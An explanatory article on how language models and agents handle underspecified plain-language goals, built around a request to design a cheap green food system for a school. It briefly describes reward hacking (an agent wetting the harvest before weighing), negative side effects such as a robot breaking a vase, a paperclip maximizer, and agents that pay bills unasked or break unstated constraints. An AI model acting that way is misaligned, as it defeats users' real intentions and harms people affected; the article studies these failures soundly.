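# Giving a language model an open-ended real-world goal in plain words

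## What is being asked of the model

An open-ended real-world goal is an outcome that someone wants in the world and describes without a full list of conditions or a test of success. People now give such goals, in ordinary sentences, to language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. One example is "Design a cheap green food production system", which leaves out the place, the budget, the crops and the people who will eat them.

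A user who types this sentence hopes for a system they can build, so a useful answer would say what to grow and where, how much water, power and labour the system needs, what the equipment costs, what order to do things in, and how much food to expect in the first year. The user also wants things the sentence does not mention: the food should be safe to eat, the site should be legal, and the system should not drain the neighbours' well. The *request* is the sentence itself. The *intended goal* is the outcome the user wants, including its unstated limits. A *plan* is a set of actions, with their order and conditions, meant to bring about that goal.

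### Language models and instruction training

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. It takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A program picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Repeating this loop produces every long answer, including a farm plan. In training, an algorithm compares the network's predictions with real text, much of it from the web, and adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable.

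OpenAI's GPT-3, described in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), had 175 billion parameters, ten times as many as any earlier model of its type. Users could give it a new task purely in text, with an instruction or a few worked examples, without retraining it.

Training a language model only to predict text does not make it answer requests. For example, the line "design a cheap green food production system" might appear on a web page in a list of student projects, where the most likely continuation is the next project. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that predicting the next token on a web page is a different objective from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. They trained GPT-3 further, in three stages.

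1. Human labellers, from a team of 40 contractors, wrote examples of good answers, and the researchers trained the model to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts (a prompt is the text a user submits).
2. Labellers ranked several outputs for the same prompt, over some 33,000 prompts. From the rankings the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which output a labeller would prefer.
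3. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, a method of training by trial and score, to adjust the language model so that its answers earned higher marks from the reward model.

Labellers preferred the answers of the resulting model, InstructGPT, to those of GPT-3 at the same size about 85% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. InstructGPT also followed explicit constraints more reliably, which matters when a user adds "for under 500 dollars". It still made simple mistakes, such as responding to an instruction with a false premise as if the premise were true.

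Ouyang and colleagues wanted the model to act on both explicit intentions and implicit ones, such as being truthful and avoiding harm. Their training measures something narrower. They acknowledge that it fits the model to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their labellers and themselves. Those labellers judged text. If a prompt had asked for a food system, they would have ranked the written descriptions, and nobody would have built the systems to find out which was better.

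### The model as adviser and the model as agent

There are two ways to use a model that answers the food request. As an *adviser*, it writes the plan and people carry it out by buying the pumps, sowing the seed and dealing with the council. They also fix the plan as they go, often without noticing. For example, a grower who reads "water the seedlings" knows not to do it at noon in a heatwave. They can also skip any step that looks foolish or dangerous.

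An *agent* is a language model connected to tools that let it act as well as write. The forum post *Can current LLMs be trusted to produce paperclips safely* describes a small program that lets GPT-4, a successor to GPT-3, play a computer game about making paperclips. The program turns the state of the game and the available moves into text, prompts the model with that text to choose a move, and repeats. A food-growing agent would work the same way, with sensor readings in place of the game state, and orders to suppliers and commands to valves and lamps in place of the moves.

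An adviser's bad paragraph does nothing until a person acts on it, but an agent working in a loop can act on a bad decision itself, for example by opening a valve. Unlike a written plan, though, the agent can change course when it receives new readings. How much is at stake depends on the tools and the task. Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, observe that a single robot arm is more constrained than an agent with a web browser, and that choosing music for a user offers fewer chances to do damage than cleaning a room. They add that an agent has to know more about the user's intentions as tasks become more complex. An agent running a food system with a bank account and a water supply has powerful tools, many chances to do damage and a complex task.

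Many real arrangements fall in between, such as a model that drafts purchase orders for a person to approve. But models are increasingly being used as agents. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists the growing deployment and capabilities of autonomous agents among the main developments of the past year.

### From reward functions to English

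Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. For years its standard way to represent a goal was a formula, an approach that came from reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes an action, receives an observation and a number called the reward, and learns to choose actions that maximize the average or the discounted sum of rewards (discounting gives later rewards less weight). The rule that produces the reward is the *reward function*. In a video game, the score can serve as the reward function. Ordering food, answering emails and running a business have no score, as Leike and colleagues point out, and the user has only an implicit understanding of what would count as success.

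The food request shows the difficulty. Somebody who had to write its reward function might begin with

reward = kilograms harvested − *a* × cost − *b* × emissions

where *a* and *b* set how much a dollar and a kilogram of carbon dioxide count against a kilogram of food. Anything missing from the formula has a weight of zero. An agent that maximised this reward would have no reason to spare the groundwater, and it would favour cucumbers, which are nearly all water, over beans. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) names two ways in which such formulas go wrong. *Negative side effects* arise because an objective that covers one task implicitly expresses indifference to everything else in the environment. *Reward hacking* occurs when an easy trick satisfies the formula and defeats its purpose, as when an agent hoses down the harvest just before it goes on the scales. The number of kilograms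 is a *proxy*, something measurable that stands in for what the user wants, and both faults come from the gap between the two.

Leike and colleagues proposed that users give feedback on an agent's behaviour instead of trying to write the formula. A reward model would learn from that feedback what the user wanted, and reinforcement learning would train the agent to achieve it. They state that the proposal assumes that a machine can learn a user's intentions accurately enough and that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour. The second assumption is harder to rely on for a farm than for a paragraph of text, because a farm's outcome may take a season to appear.

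Language models then made it practical to write the goal in English instead. Huang, Abbeel and colleagues tried an early version of this in *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners*, using GPT-3 and Codex, a related model for computer code. They gave the models household tasks such as "make breakfast", together with one worked example, and asked for a list of steps that a simulated person in a simulated home could perform. The larger models wrote very plausible lists, but the simulator could run only 18% of them. For example, a model might write "microwave the chocolate milk" when the simulator had no such action. When the researchers replaced each phrase with the nearest permitted action, the figure rose to 79%, although human judges found the resulting lists somewhat less correct. These models are several generations old, so the percentages don't describe current ones, but people still give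 models goals in a few words of English, without a formula.

The forum post *Natural language alignment*, from the period of GPT-4, argues that a short command need not contain all the information needed to carry it out. The model has absorbed a detailed picture of the world from its training text, and the command only has to refer to something in that picture. "Green" works in the food request, on this view, because the model has read a great deal about what people mean by it. The post applies the argument to a hard case, the instruction to an advanced system to "be aligned" in the sense that alignment researchers have in mind. One commenter recalls that newcomers had long asked why one could not just tell the machine what one wants, and that researchers used to discount the idea. The commenter argues that they no longer can, since "there are now literally agents pursuing goals stated in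 English". Another commenter warns that if engineers attach a language model to separate planning components, those components may search out whatever the language model wrongly approves of.

Developers now use the reward function earlier, to train the model long before the user makes a request. The forum glossary entry *Outer Alignment*, last edited in April 2025, still defines the term as the problem of specifying a reward function that captures human preferences. The developer therefore states what is wanted in the training objective, and the user states it in the request. A model may answer the food request badly because the user's wording lacked detail or because training rewarded the wrong sort of answer.

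### The pencil plan

A small experiment from the GPT-3 period shows how people first argued about goals in English. It draws on a thought experiment called the paperclip maximizer. *Paperclip maximizer*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, defines it as an agent that always prefers whichever action it expects to lead to more paperclips. The agent places no value on anything else, including human life.

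In an online discussion, one participant suggested that language models offered a way to avoid the problem. The participant argued that a model asked for a plan to make many paperclips will describe a plan that does only that. If the request also says that the plan should be aligned, the most probable continuation is an aligned plan, just as a request for a poem about pirates yields a poem about pirates. The argument relied heavily on this claim about probability. An opponent replied that the model's objective was still to predict text, and that the text following an announcement of a perfectly aligned plan need not be such a plan.

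The participant then asked GPT-3 for a plan to make as many pencils as possible, "aligned to human values". GPT-3 replied with a one-sentence plan to use the most sustainable materials, the most efficient manufacturing process and the most ethical distribution. The participant conceded that this was not detailed enough to be useful, but thought it showed some basic understanding of human values.

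That reading has some merit. The request did not mention sustainability or distribution, and GPT-3 added both as things that people who care about values would care about. But the sentence does not identify a type of wood, a factory or a number of pencils, so nobody could carry it out. It also could not settle the dispute, because a plan without actions has no consequences to judge.

GPT-4 gave a longer answer to a similar goal. *PaperclipGPT 4* told it that its only goal was to maximise paperclip production, and it opened with a plan under five headings: assess resources, optimise production, scale up, cut costs, and monitor the results. Under these headings, it advised investing in machinery, hiring workers and negotiating better prices for raw materials. All of this was generic enough to apply equally well to making staplers. GPT-4 also promised to proceed in a "sustainable manner", although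 the user hadn't asked for that. Both exchanges are old and don't show what current models can do.

### Three places where the request can go wrong

Getting from the request to a harvest means working out what the user meant, making a plan to achieve it, and turning that plan into a real-world result. Undated forum notes by Eli sketch a system that follows similar steps. One component interprets a plain-language request such as "cure cancer" and asks the user follow-up questions where it is unsure. Another generates many possible plans and simulates how each would play out. A model of the user's preferences ranks the plans, the user inspects the best, and either the user or the AI carries one out. Because these components are separate, an engineer could check each in turn. A language model, by contrast, may interpret the request and plan in one stream of text, and may never state in its answer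 which interpretation it chose.

Suppose the user runs a school kitchen in a dry city and wants fresh vegetables for 200 pupils. The model takes "cheap" in the request to mean the lowest cost per kilogram of protein, and designs a soya farm on rented land two hours away. The farm might run perfectly and still be useless to the school. The request was underspecified, meaning that it allowed several readings, including this one.

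A model can understand the user's goal and still propose a plan that is not valid, meaning that its actions, carried out in the order given, do not lead to the goal. Suppose the model proposes a rooftop greenhouse in which fish tanks supply the nutrients for the vegetables, and the plan puts a full stock of fish into the tanks in the first week. The bacteria that turn fish waste into plant food take several weeks to establish themselves, and in the meantime ammonia from the waste builds up and kills the fish. A kitchen manager with no experience of fish farming could easily read the plan and see nothing wrong.

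A plan with the right steps and correct arithmetic can be good when the model writes it and no longer fit the greenhouse later. The supplier might send a different variety of lettuce, the pump might fail over a holiday weekend, or the caretaker who knew how to test the water might take another job. If an agent is in charge, an acidity sensor might lose its calibration while the agent keeps correcting a fault that doesn't exist.

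These failures can look much alike to the school, since each leaves it with no vegetables to serve, but their remedies differ. Asking who would eat the food would have prevented the soya farm, and a check by someone who has kept fish would have caught the stocking error. Neither would have kept the pump running over the holiday. That would have required a person or an agent able to notice that the pump had stopped and do something about it.

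## What the words of the request leave open

A soya farm two hours from the city, a rooftop greenhouse and a shed full of mushrooms all fit the request "Design a cheap green food production system", but the manager of the school kitchen would reject at least one of them. A request is *underspecified* when it and its context leave several outcomes open and the user would not accept all of them.

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a request to an agent is underspecified when its words and the available context do not determine a single intended sequence of actions. In one of the paper's examples, a user tells an agent to "handle" a payment request. The agent could pay it, reject it or ask the user what to do, and it pays. The strict definition suits an agent that is about to spend money,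 but it suits a farm plan less well. It would count a request as underspecified merely for not naming the shop that sells the buckets, even though the kitchen manager would accept buckets from any shop.

Both definitions depend on context. If the manager had told the model about the 200 pupils, the dry city and the need for fresh vegetables, the same seven words would no longer fit the soya farm.

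People often confuse underspecification with three other problems, all of which the food request also has.

- *Ambiguity* means that the words themselves have more than one meaning. A "green food production system" could be an environmentally friendly way to produce food, or a way to produce green food, such as lettuce and spinach.
- *Vagueness* means that a word has no sharp boundary. Suppose "cheap" means cheap to build. A system that costs $300 is cheap for a school and one that costs $300,000 is not, but people would disagree about $8,000.
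- *Conflict between aims* arises when the user wants two things and more of one means less of the other. If the pump that uses the least electricity also costs the most, the user cannot have both the cheapest pump and the greenest one.

A request can be free of ambiguity, vagueness and conflict and still be underspecified. The word "food" is clear enough, but it leaves open which food the model should grow. The user can clear up an ambiguity by rephrasing and a vague word by giving a number, but to resolve a conflict they have to decide what matters more.

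### What the sentence omits

A model that designs the system has to settle at least the following questions, whether or not it mentions them in its answer.

- Which food? Lettuce is ready to pick within weeks and supplies almost no energy. Potatoes supply plenty and take months.
- For how many people, and how much of their diet? A school might grow salad for 200 lunches on its roof, but it could not grow everything those pupils eat there.
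- Where? In a dry city the design may have to recycle its water. On a wet hillside drainage matters more.
- By when? A kitchen that needs vegetables this term cannot wait for fruit trees.
- Cheap for whom? Volunteers can make a system cheap for the school by working unpaid. A system can also be cheap to build and expensive to run, which suits a school with a small grant and a large annual budget but not the reverse.
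- Green by which measure? The user may care most about greenhouse gases, land, water or pollution.
- What must the plan not sacrifice? The cheapest eggs may come from crowded cages, and the cheapest land may be a field that a family has farmed for decades without a legal title. Automation could cost a gardener their job. Some pupils cannot eat certain foods for medical or religious reasons.

The answers affect one another. For example, a ten-week deadline rules out most foods that could supply a large share of anyone's calories.

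### Green by which measure

Published measurements show how much depends on the meaning of "green". A *life-cycle assessment* adds up the environmental effects of a product over the stages of its production. Poore and Nemecek (2018), in *Reducing food's environmental impacts through producers and consumers*, combined 570 such studies, covering 40 products and about 38,700 farms in 119 countries. They measured greenhouse gas emissions, land use, water use and two forms of pollution, from the manufacture of fertiliser to the shop shelf. They give emissions in kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent (CO₂e), which counts methane and other gases as the amount of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect.

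The table compares four foods that a school might consider. An asterisk marks a conversion from published figures using standard nutrient contents.

| | Potatoes | Rice | Tomatoes | Chicken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emissions per kg of food (kg CO₂e) | 0.5 | 4.5 | 2.1 | 9.9 |
| Emissions per 1,000 kcal (kg CO₂e) | 0.6 | 1.2 | 12* | 8* |
| Emissions per 100 g of protein (kg CO₂e) | 2.2* | 6.2* | 24* | 5.7 |
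| Land per 1,000 kcal (m² for one year) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 4.4* | 10* |
| US shop price per 1,000 kcal, May 2026 | $2.60* | $0.65* | $30* | $7.70* |

The first row comes from Our World in Data's *Greenhouse gas emissions per kilogram of food product*, a chart that uses the same database and gives a figure for poultry meat in general. The other environmental figures start from Poore and Nemecek's averages. The prices start from The Basket Index's *What groceries actually cost right now*, which compiles official US data. These are retail prices, so they are only a rough guide to what the food costs to grow.

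Tomatoes and chicken change places between the first row and the second. A kilogram of tomatoes causes about a fifth of the emissions of a kilogram of chicken, but it contains only about 180 kcal, against 1,200 kcal in a kilogram of lean chicken breast. Dividing emissions by calories gives

- tomatoes: 2.09 ÷ 0.18 ≈ 12 kg CO₂e per 1,000 kcal
- chicken: 9.87 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 8 kg CO₂e per 1,000 kcal

Chicken with its skin on has more calories per kilogram, so its figure would be even lower, nearer 5. Quartz's *By calorie broccoli is a bigger carbon emitter than chicken* describes the same reversal for broccoli. Tomatoes do better than chicken again if the measure is land used per calorie.

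The ranking of rice and potatoes also depends on the measure. Per calorie, potatoes cause half the emissions of rice, but rice takes less land and costs about a quarter as much. Rice causes lower emissions than chicken by weight and slightly higher emissions by protein, although the gap between 6.2 and 5.7 is too small to rely on.

Some reversals need no conversion. Maize causes more emissions than potatoes by weight (1.7 kg against 0.46 kg) but less per 1,000 kcal (0.4 kg against 0.6 kg). For 100 grams of protein, nuts cause 0.3 kg of emissions and poultry 5.7 kg, partly because nut trees can store carbon for a time. But nuts need slightly more land, 7.9 square metres against 7.1.

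None of these units is right for every purpose. Poore and Nemecek group foods by their main role in the diet, so they report emissions per kilogram for tomatoes, which few people eat for the calories, and per 100 grams of protein for poultry. Our World in Data's *Greenhouse gas emissions per 1000 kilocalories* fills in the missing combinations with food-composition data. Its *FAQs on the Environmental Impacts of Food* says the most useful comparison depends on the question. If the pupils already get enough rice and bread but lack vegetables, comparing emissions per calorie would steer the kitchen away from the vegetables they need. For a relief agency feeding hungry people, calories would be a sensible basis. The choice of unit is therefore part of the goal, but the request doesn't specify one.

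Emissions also vary widely between producers of the same food. The lowest-emission tenth of tomato production causes 0.4 kg of CO₂e or less per kilogram, against the average of 2.1 kg. At 0.4 kg, tomatoes cause about 2 kg per 1,000 kcal, well below average chicken. *Environmental impact of Global Food Production*, an analysis of nearly all the food that countries reported producing in 2017, found that rankings of foods by environmental efficiency differ sharply among countries. A model cannot properly answer "which food is greenest?" until it knows where and how each food will be grown.

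A user also can't pick one measure of environmental impact and expect the others to improve with it. Poore and Nemecek compared pairs of impacts among producers of similar foods, and in 26 of 32 comparisons, one impact explained 30% or less of the variation in the other. Sometimes improving one makes another worse. On Northern European barley farms that already have low emissions, halving the land used can multiply emissions per kilogram of grain by 2.5. Of nine changes in farming practice that Poore and Nemecek assessed, only two reliably reduced both land use and emissions: growing a mix of crops instead of one, and improving degraded pasture.

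### Choosing between cheap and green

Suppose the user measures "green" by greenhouse gases and "cheap" by the daily cost of food per person. The two aims are compatible up to a point. In *Climate impacts and monetary costs of healthy diets worldwide*, Bai, Martinez and colleagues (2025) used 2021 prices and emissions data to compare several diets that all met the same nutritional standard. They report average costs in dollars adjusted for differences in price levels between countries.

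- A healthy diet made up of foods in the proportions that each country consumes them costs $9.96 a day and causes 2.44 kg of CO₂e.
- A healthy diet made up of each country's cheapest foods costs $3.68 and causes 1.65 kg.
- A healthy diet made up of each country's lowest-emission foods costs $6.95 and causes 0.67 kg.

The first diet costs more and produces more emissions than either of the others, so a user who cares only about cost and emissions has no reason to choose it. In *Adopting low-cost ‘healthy’ diets could cut food emissions by one-third* (Quiroz, 2026), Elena Martinez, one of the researchers, says that low cost and low emissions overlap because producing cheaper food tends to use less fossil fuel and convert less land.

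Suppose that one food system would supply the cheapest diet and another the lowest-emission diet, and that the user already knows the cost and emissions of each. More research into the two systems would not settle which one to choose, because the user has not said how much extra they would pay to avoid a kilogram of emissions.

The sum is short. The greener diet costs $3.27 more a day and avoids 0.98 kg of CO₂e, which works out at about $3.34 per kilogram. One way to state the trade-off is to give each option a score,

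score = cost + *w* × emissions

where *w* is the amount in dollars that the user would pay to avoid a kilogram of CO₂e, and the lowest score wins. If *w* is below $3.34, the cheapest diet wins. If it is above, the greenest one does. That threshold is over $3,000 a tonne, many times any carbon tax now in force, so a user who valued emissions at the level of such a tax would choose the cheap diet. A user with a strict climate target might not.

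A mixed diet gives the user a third option. Animal foods account for most of the emissions that the greener diet avoids. Replacing only the cheapest animal foods with the lowest-emission ones, such as sardines, adds $1.52 a day and avoids 0.71 kg of emissions. Using the averages from Bai and colleagues, the mixed diet costs $5.20 a day and causes 0.94 kg of emissions. It is the best of the three if *w* is between about $2.14 and $6.50. Such a compromise is often worth finding, but it costs more than the cheapest diet and causes more emissions than the greenest, so the user still has to state a preference.

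The user can state the trade-off as a limit instead of a price. "Spend no more than $4 a day and keep emissions as low as you can" selects the cheapest of the three diets. "Keep emissions under 1 kg a day and spend as little as you can" selects the mixed one. The words "cheap" and "green" alone don't favour any of the three, so a model that recommends one without stating a trade-off has chosen the trade-off for the user. The request doesn't specify one, though the model might infer a good one from the context or ask.

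### Why no wording closes every gap

A longer request that answered all seven questions and gave a figure for *w* would prevent many failures. But according to two arguments from different fields, any wording will leave some gaps.

Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber, who taught design and city planning at Berkeley, argued in *Dilemmas in a General Theory of Planning* (1973) that problems of social planning have no definitive formulation. A chess problem comes with everything the solver needs to know, but they held that the information needed to describe a planning problem depends on the solutions under consideration. A planner who blames a city's poverty on low wages needs facts about employers, while one who blames poor education needs facts about schools. To list every relevant question in advance, the planner would have to think of every possible solution first.

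The same thing happens with the school greenhouse. The manager had no reason to think about fish when writing the request, and has no opinion about how many a tank should hold until the model proposes them. The proposal then raises questions about animal welfare, the smell, and who feeds the fish in August. A proposal to grow mushrooms would raise different questions.

The argument is stronger for larger projects. Rittel and Webber were writing about public policy, where the people affected often disagree about what the problem is. The request could refer to a rooftop garden for one school, which is much closer to ordinary engineering, and a good questionnaire could answer most of the open questions. It could also refer to a food system for a whole region, which would affect farmers, landowners and shoppers who want different things.

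The other argument comes from economics and law. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) starts from the *complete contingent contract*, an enforceable agreement that specifies what a hired person will receive for every action in every possible situation. Such a contract would align the hired person's interests with those of the person paying, but economists and legal scholars have long held that people can rarely write one. In one of the paper's examples, a promise to pay $200 for 100 pounds of peas delivered next Tuesday looks complete but leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

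Contracts stay incomplete for several reasons, and most of them apply to the school's request.

- People cannot foresee every situation. The manager may not know that a new building next door will shade the roof next year.
- Thinking through and writing down each case takes effort, and many cases will never arise.
- Some conditions are hard to describe or check. The manager may want vegetables that the pupils enjoy, but a third party could not easily verify that.
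- It can be better to wait. The manager may prefer to choose next year's crops after seeing what the pupils leave on their plates.

The gap in the request on the last point is deliberate, and filling it early would be a mistake. Adding terms can also do harm when only some of them are measurable. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite economists who found that paying teachers a fixed salary may be better than rewarding test scores. A teacher paid by test scores may spend less time on creative problem-solving, which is harder to measure. Similarly, if a school sets a target only for kilograms of vegetables, their taste may suffer.

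The two researchers were writing about reward functions and concluded that getting them wrong is routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the idea to language models and calls complete contracts infeasible in practice, because nobody can define the right action and reward for every possible input and output.

Language models weaken one part of the argument. Drafting used to take a lot of work, and a model can now list a hundred contingencies for a greenhouse in a minute or so. Somebody still has to read the list and decide what they want in each case. A long list also doesn't help with conditions that nobody can check, or with events that neither the model nor the manager thought of.

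### How people delegate anyway

A good reply to both arguments is that instructions don't need to be complete. People give each other incomplete instructions all the time, and the work usually gets done. A restaurant owner tells a new cook to "make something cheap for the staff", and the cook does not serve spoiled food.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield accept this and ask what makes it possible. They use an example from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, in which a robot earns a reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase later appears in its path, the robot knocks it over because the reward function does not account for vases. A person paid for each box and told nothing about vases would walk around it.

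A mover avoids breaking a vase that the agreement doesn't mention because the written agreement is only part of the contract. Courts and customs add *implied terms*, obligations that nobody wrote down but that both sides expect to apply. A mover who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job or get a bad reputation, and would probably feel ashamed. Both sides know this in advance, which is why they can risk an agreement with gaps. Implied terms also have limits, so they would not oblige the mover to finish the job if the owner had locked the door.

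The reply therefore shows that people fill gaps in the wording from a shared background, not that the wording was complete. A model has only some of the background that a human contractor has. If the school hired a local builder for the greenhouse and gave the same short instruction, the builder would rely on at least four things.

First, the builder knows general norms, such as not poisoning the children, not building on someone else's land, and not spending the whole budget on one pump. Unlike the box-carrying robot, a language model was trained on text that contains such norms.

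The builder also knows local facts from having stood on the roof, seen the water tap and met the caretaker. The model has only the local facts that the user or its tools supply, since its training data probably doesn't mention that the roof leaks.

The builder can also come back with a problem, and the two sides can change the agreement halfway through. A model can do the same if it works with the user over several weeks, but not if it answers once and stops.

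Finally, the law can hold the builder liable for a bad job, and other schools will hear about it. A model does not pay damages or lose customers in the same way, although its developer might. Training can give a model a tendency to respect the norms, but that is a different mechanism from a builder's fear of a lawsuit, and the effect of that fear on builders is not evidence that training works for models.

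Shared background norms can give different answers in different places. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield show this by changing the vase example. If the boxes contain medical equipment that injured people urgently need, nobody cares about a broken vase, but those same people may care a great deal if the vase is sacred to them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that copying one community's norms into a machine would be as hopeless as writing a complete contract, and that the machine would need a way to consult the norms of the place where it is working. For the school, those norms include what local families regard as a proper lunch, which the builder probably knows from childhood but the model has to find out.

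## Working out what the user meant, or asking

A language model can fill the gaps in the food request by inferring what the user probably wants from the words and the context, or by asking.

### Intent as a probability judgement

Bayes' rule, a basic result of probability theory, shows what a good inference has to combine:

P(goal | request, context) ∝ P(request | goal, context) × P(goal | context)

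The left side is the probability that the user has a certain goal, given what they typed and what the model knows about their situation. On the right, P(goal | context) is how likely that goal was before the user typed anything, and P(request | goal, context) is how likely a person with that goal is to choose those words. ∝ means "is proportional to". To get probabilities, one multiplies the two terms on the right for each goal under consideration, then scales the results to add up to 100%.

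Suppose the user has one of two goals, a vegetable garden for one home or a growing scheme for a whole town. People rarely call a vegetable garden a "food production system", so suppose also that someone planning a town scheme is three times as likely to use that phrase as someone planning a home garden. The table applies the rule to two users, with invented starting probabilities.

| User | Before the request: home garden | Before the request: town scheme | After the request: home garden | After the request: town scheme |
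|---|---|---|---|---|
| City official | 10% | 90% | 4% | 96% |
| Member of a household | 95% | 5% | 86% | 14% |

The same seven words most likely mean a town scheme when the official writes them and a garden when the household does. The phrase "production system" still raises the chance that the household has something bigger in mind, from 5% to 14%.

Context changes the likely meaning of the other words too. To the official, "cheap" may mean a low cost per resident, and "green" may refer to the city's emissions target. A household is more likely to mean a low bill at the garden centre and food grown without pesticides.

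The rule also explains why a model does not need to ask about everything. Almost every user wants food that is safe to eat, so asking about it would waste their time. The number of people to feed varies widely between users and is hard to infer from the wording, so a guess will often be wrong.

A language model does not normally write out such a calculation. Its guess comes from patterns in its training text, which may not fit the user. If most of the garden plans in that text come from rainy places, the model will assume that a school in a dry city gets plenty of rain unless the user mentions the climate.

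### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the core of the Spec is a *chain of command*, a framework for deciding which instructions apply when those of OpenAI, a developer and a user conflict. The framework also covers underspecified instructions, where OpenAI expects an agent to fill in missing details itself while carefully controlling its side effects in the world. A food-growing agent that followed this rule could choose a variety of lettuce on its own, but it should be far more careful about draining a tank.

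Writing about an earlier edition of its Model Spec, OpenAI said its models should work to understand the user's goals and should clarify assumptions and uncertain details. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, gives the rule as "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". The rule is a guideline, so users and developers can override it.

The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, the equivalent document for its Claude models, gives similar guidance. It says Claude should interpret instructions neither too literally nor too liberally, respect the user's unstated standards, such as keeping to the programming language a project already uses, and ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. On long tasks that Claude carries out alone, the constitution says that pausing for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive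 action.

These rules leave the model to judge when to ask. That depends on how likely a wrong guess is, how much damage it would do, and how much trouble asking would cause.

### When a question pays

Suppose a request has two possible readings, one 70% likely and the other 30%. A result that fits the right reading is worth 100 points to the user, and asking a question subtracts 10 points for the time and annoyance. The model can assume the more likely reading, or it can ask and then act on the answer.

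| Value of acting on the wrong reading | Assume | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−50) = 55 | 100 − 10 = 90 |
| 80 | 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 80 = 94 | 100 − 10 = 90 |

A value of −50 might represent an agent renting a field and buying a tractor for a school that wanted a rooftop greenhouse. A value of 80 might represent a greenhouse plan that features lettuce when the kitchen preferred spinach, since nearly all of the plan would still be usable. The model's uncertainty is the same in both cases, and asking is better only when a wrong guess would do serious damage.

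More generally, let *p* be the probability of the likelier reading, *V* the value of acting on the right reading, *W* the value of acting on the wrong one, and *c* the cost of the question. Asking pays when

(1 − *p*) × (*V* − *W*) > *c*

Asking is worthwhile when the chance of a wrong guess times the loss it would cause is greater than the cost of asking. For the rented field, the chance of a wrong guess must be above 10 ÷ 150, or about 7%. For the lettuce, it must be above 10 ÷ 20, or 50%, which can't happen when there are only two readings and the model picks the more likely one.

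These calculations assume that the user's reply always shows what they meant, but the user may misunderstand the question or answer it wrongly. In the rented field example, asking is still better than assuming if the reply leads the model to the right interpretation more than 77% of the time.

Questions also vary in how much they delay the work and try the user's patience. A user at the keyboard can answer in seconds, but an agent that stops at midnight to ask which pump to order may get nothing more done until morning. If a model asks about every gap in the food request, the user may give up before it has designed anything.

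### Recognising ambiguity without asking about it

A model can apply this reasoning only if it notices that a request has more than one reading. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) found that models often do notice when asked to check. They gave 1,000 short factual questions, 575 of them ambiguous, to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Alibaba. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. In one setting the models had to answer the questions, and in another they had to judge whether each question was ambiguous.

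Most models correctly labelled between 60% and 80% of the ambiguous questions when asked to judge them, but nearly always gave a direct answer when asked to answer them. Even the models that asked for clarification most often, from Anthropic's Claude family, did so in only about 5% of their replies to ambiguous questions.

The researchers also gave the models relevant passages from Wikipedia, which raised average accuracy on ambiguous questions from 46% to 55% and made the models even less likely to ask. Even passages with facts about every film of *Annie* would not show which one the user meant.

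The gap between recognising and asking is real but probably smaller than those percentages suggest. Many models also labelled clear questions as ambiguous, so part of their success at recognising ambiguity came from overusing the label. In the answering test, models were told to answer, which discourages questions. The models tested, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5, are also old by now. Su and Cardie suspect, but did not test, that training causes the gap, because it rewards replies that people rate as helpful and an answer tends to look more helpful than a question.

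One of their smaller findings was that people often explained why a question was ambiguous by pointing to its scope, while models did so less often and tended instead to point out that two people or things shared a name. For example, the scope of "Where did fighting happen in WWI?" is unclear because the question could call for a continent or a single battle. Most of the gaps in the food request also concern scope, such as how many people to feed and how much of their diet to supply.

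### What agents do when part of the task is missing

An agent that guesses wrongly what the user meant acts on that guess. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on 48 computer tasks such as transcribing audio and setting the permissions on a folder. Each model ran in four *harnesses*, the programs that supply a model with tools and manage what it sees. Every task had a complete version and six incomplete ones, in which the goal, the context or the constraints were either ambiguous or missing. Three attempts at each combination made 20,160 runs.

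A run counted as a success only if the agent both finished the intended task and kept to the intended constraints, which the researchers checked separately. Nobody replied when an agent asked a question, so the last column is an estimate. It replaces each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version.

| What was wrong with the request | Finished the task | Kept to the constraints | Success | Estimated success with replies |
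|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraint | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraint | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

When the request lacked a clear goal, the agents mostly failed to finish. This is fairly safe, because the user can see that the work is not done. Missing constraints are more worrying. When the request left them out, the agents finished as often as they did with complete instructions, but every finished run broke at least one of the missing constraints. In the food example, an agent might build a working irrigation system that draws its water from the neighbours' well.

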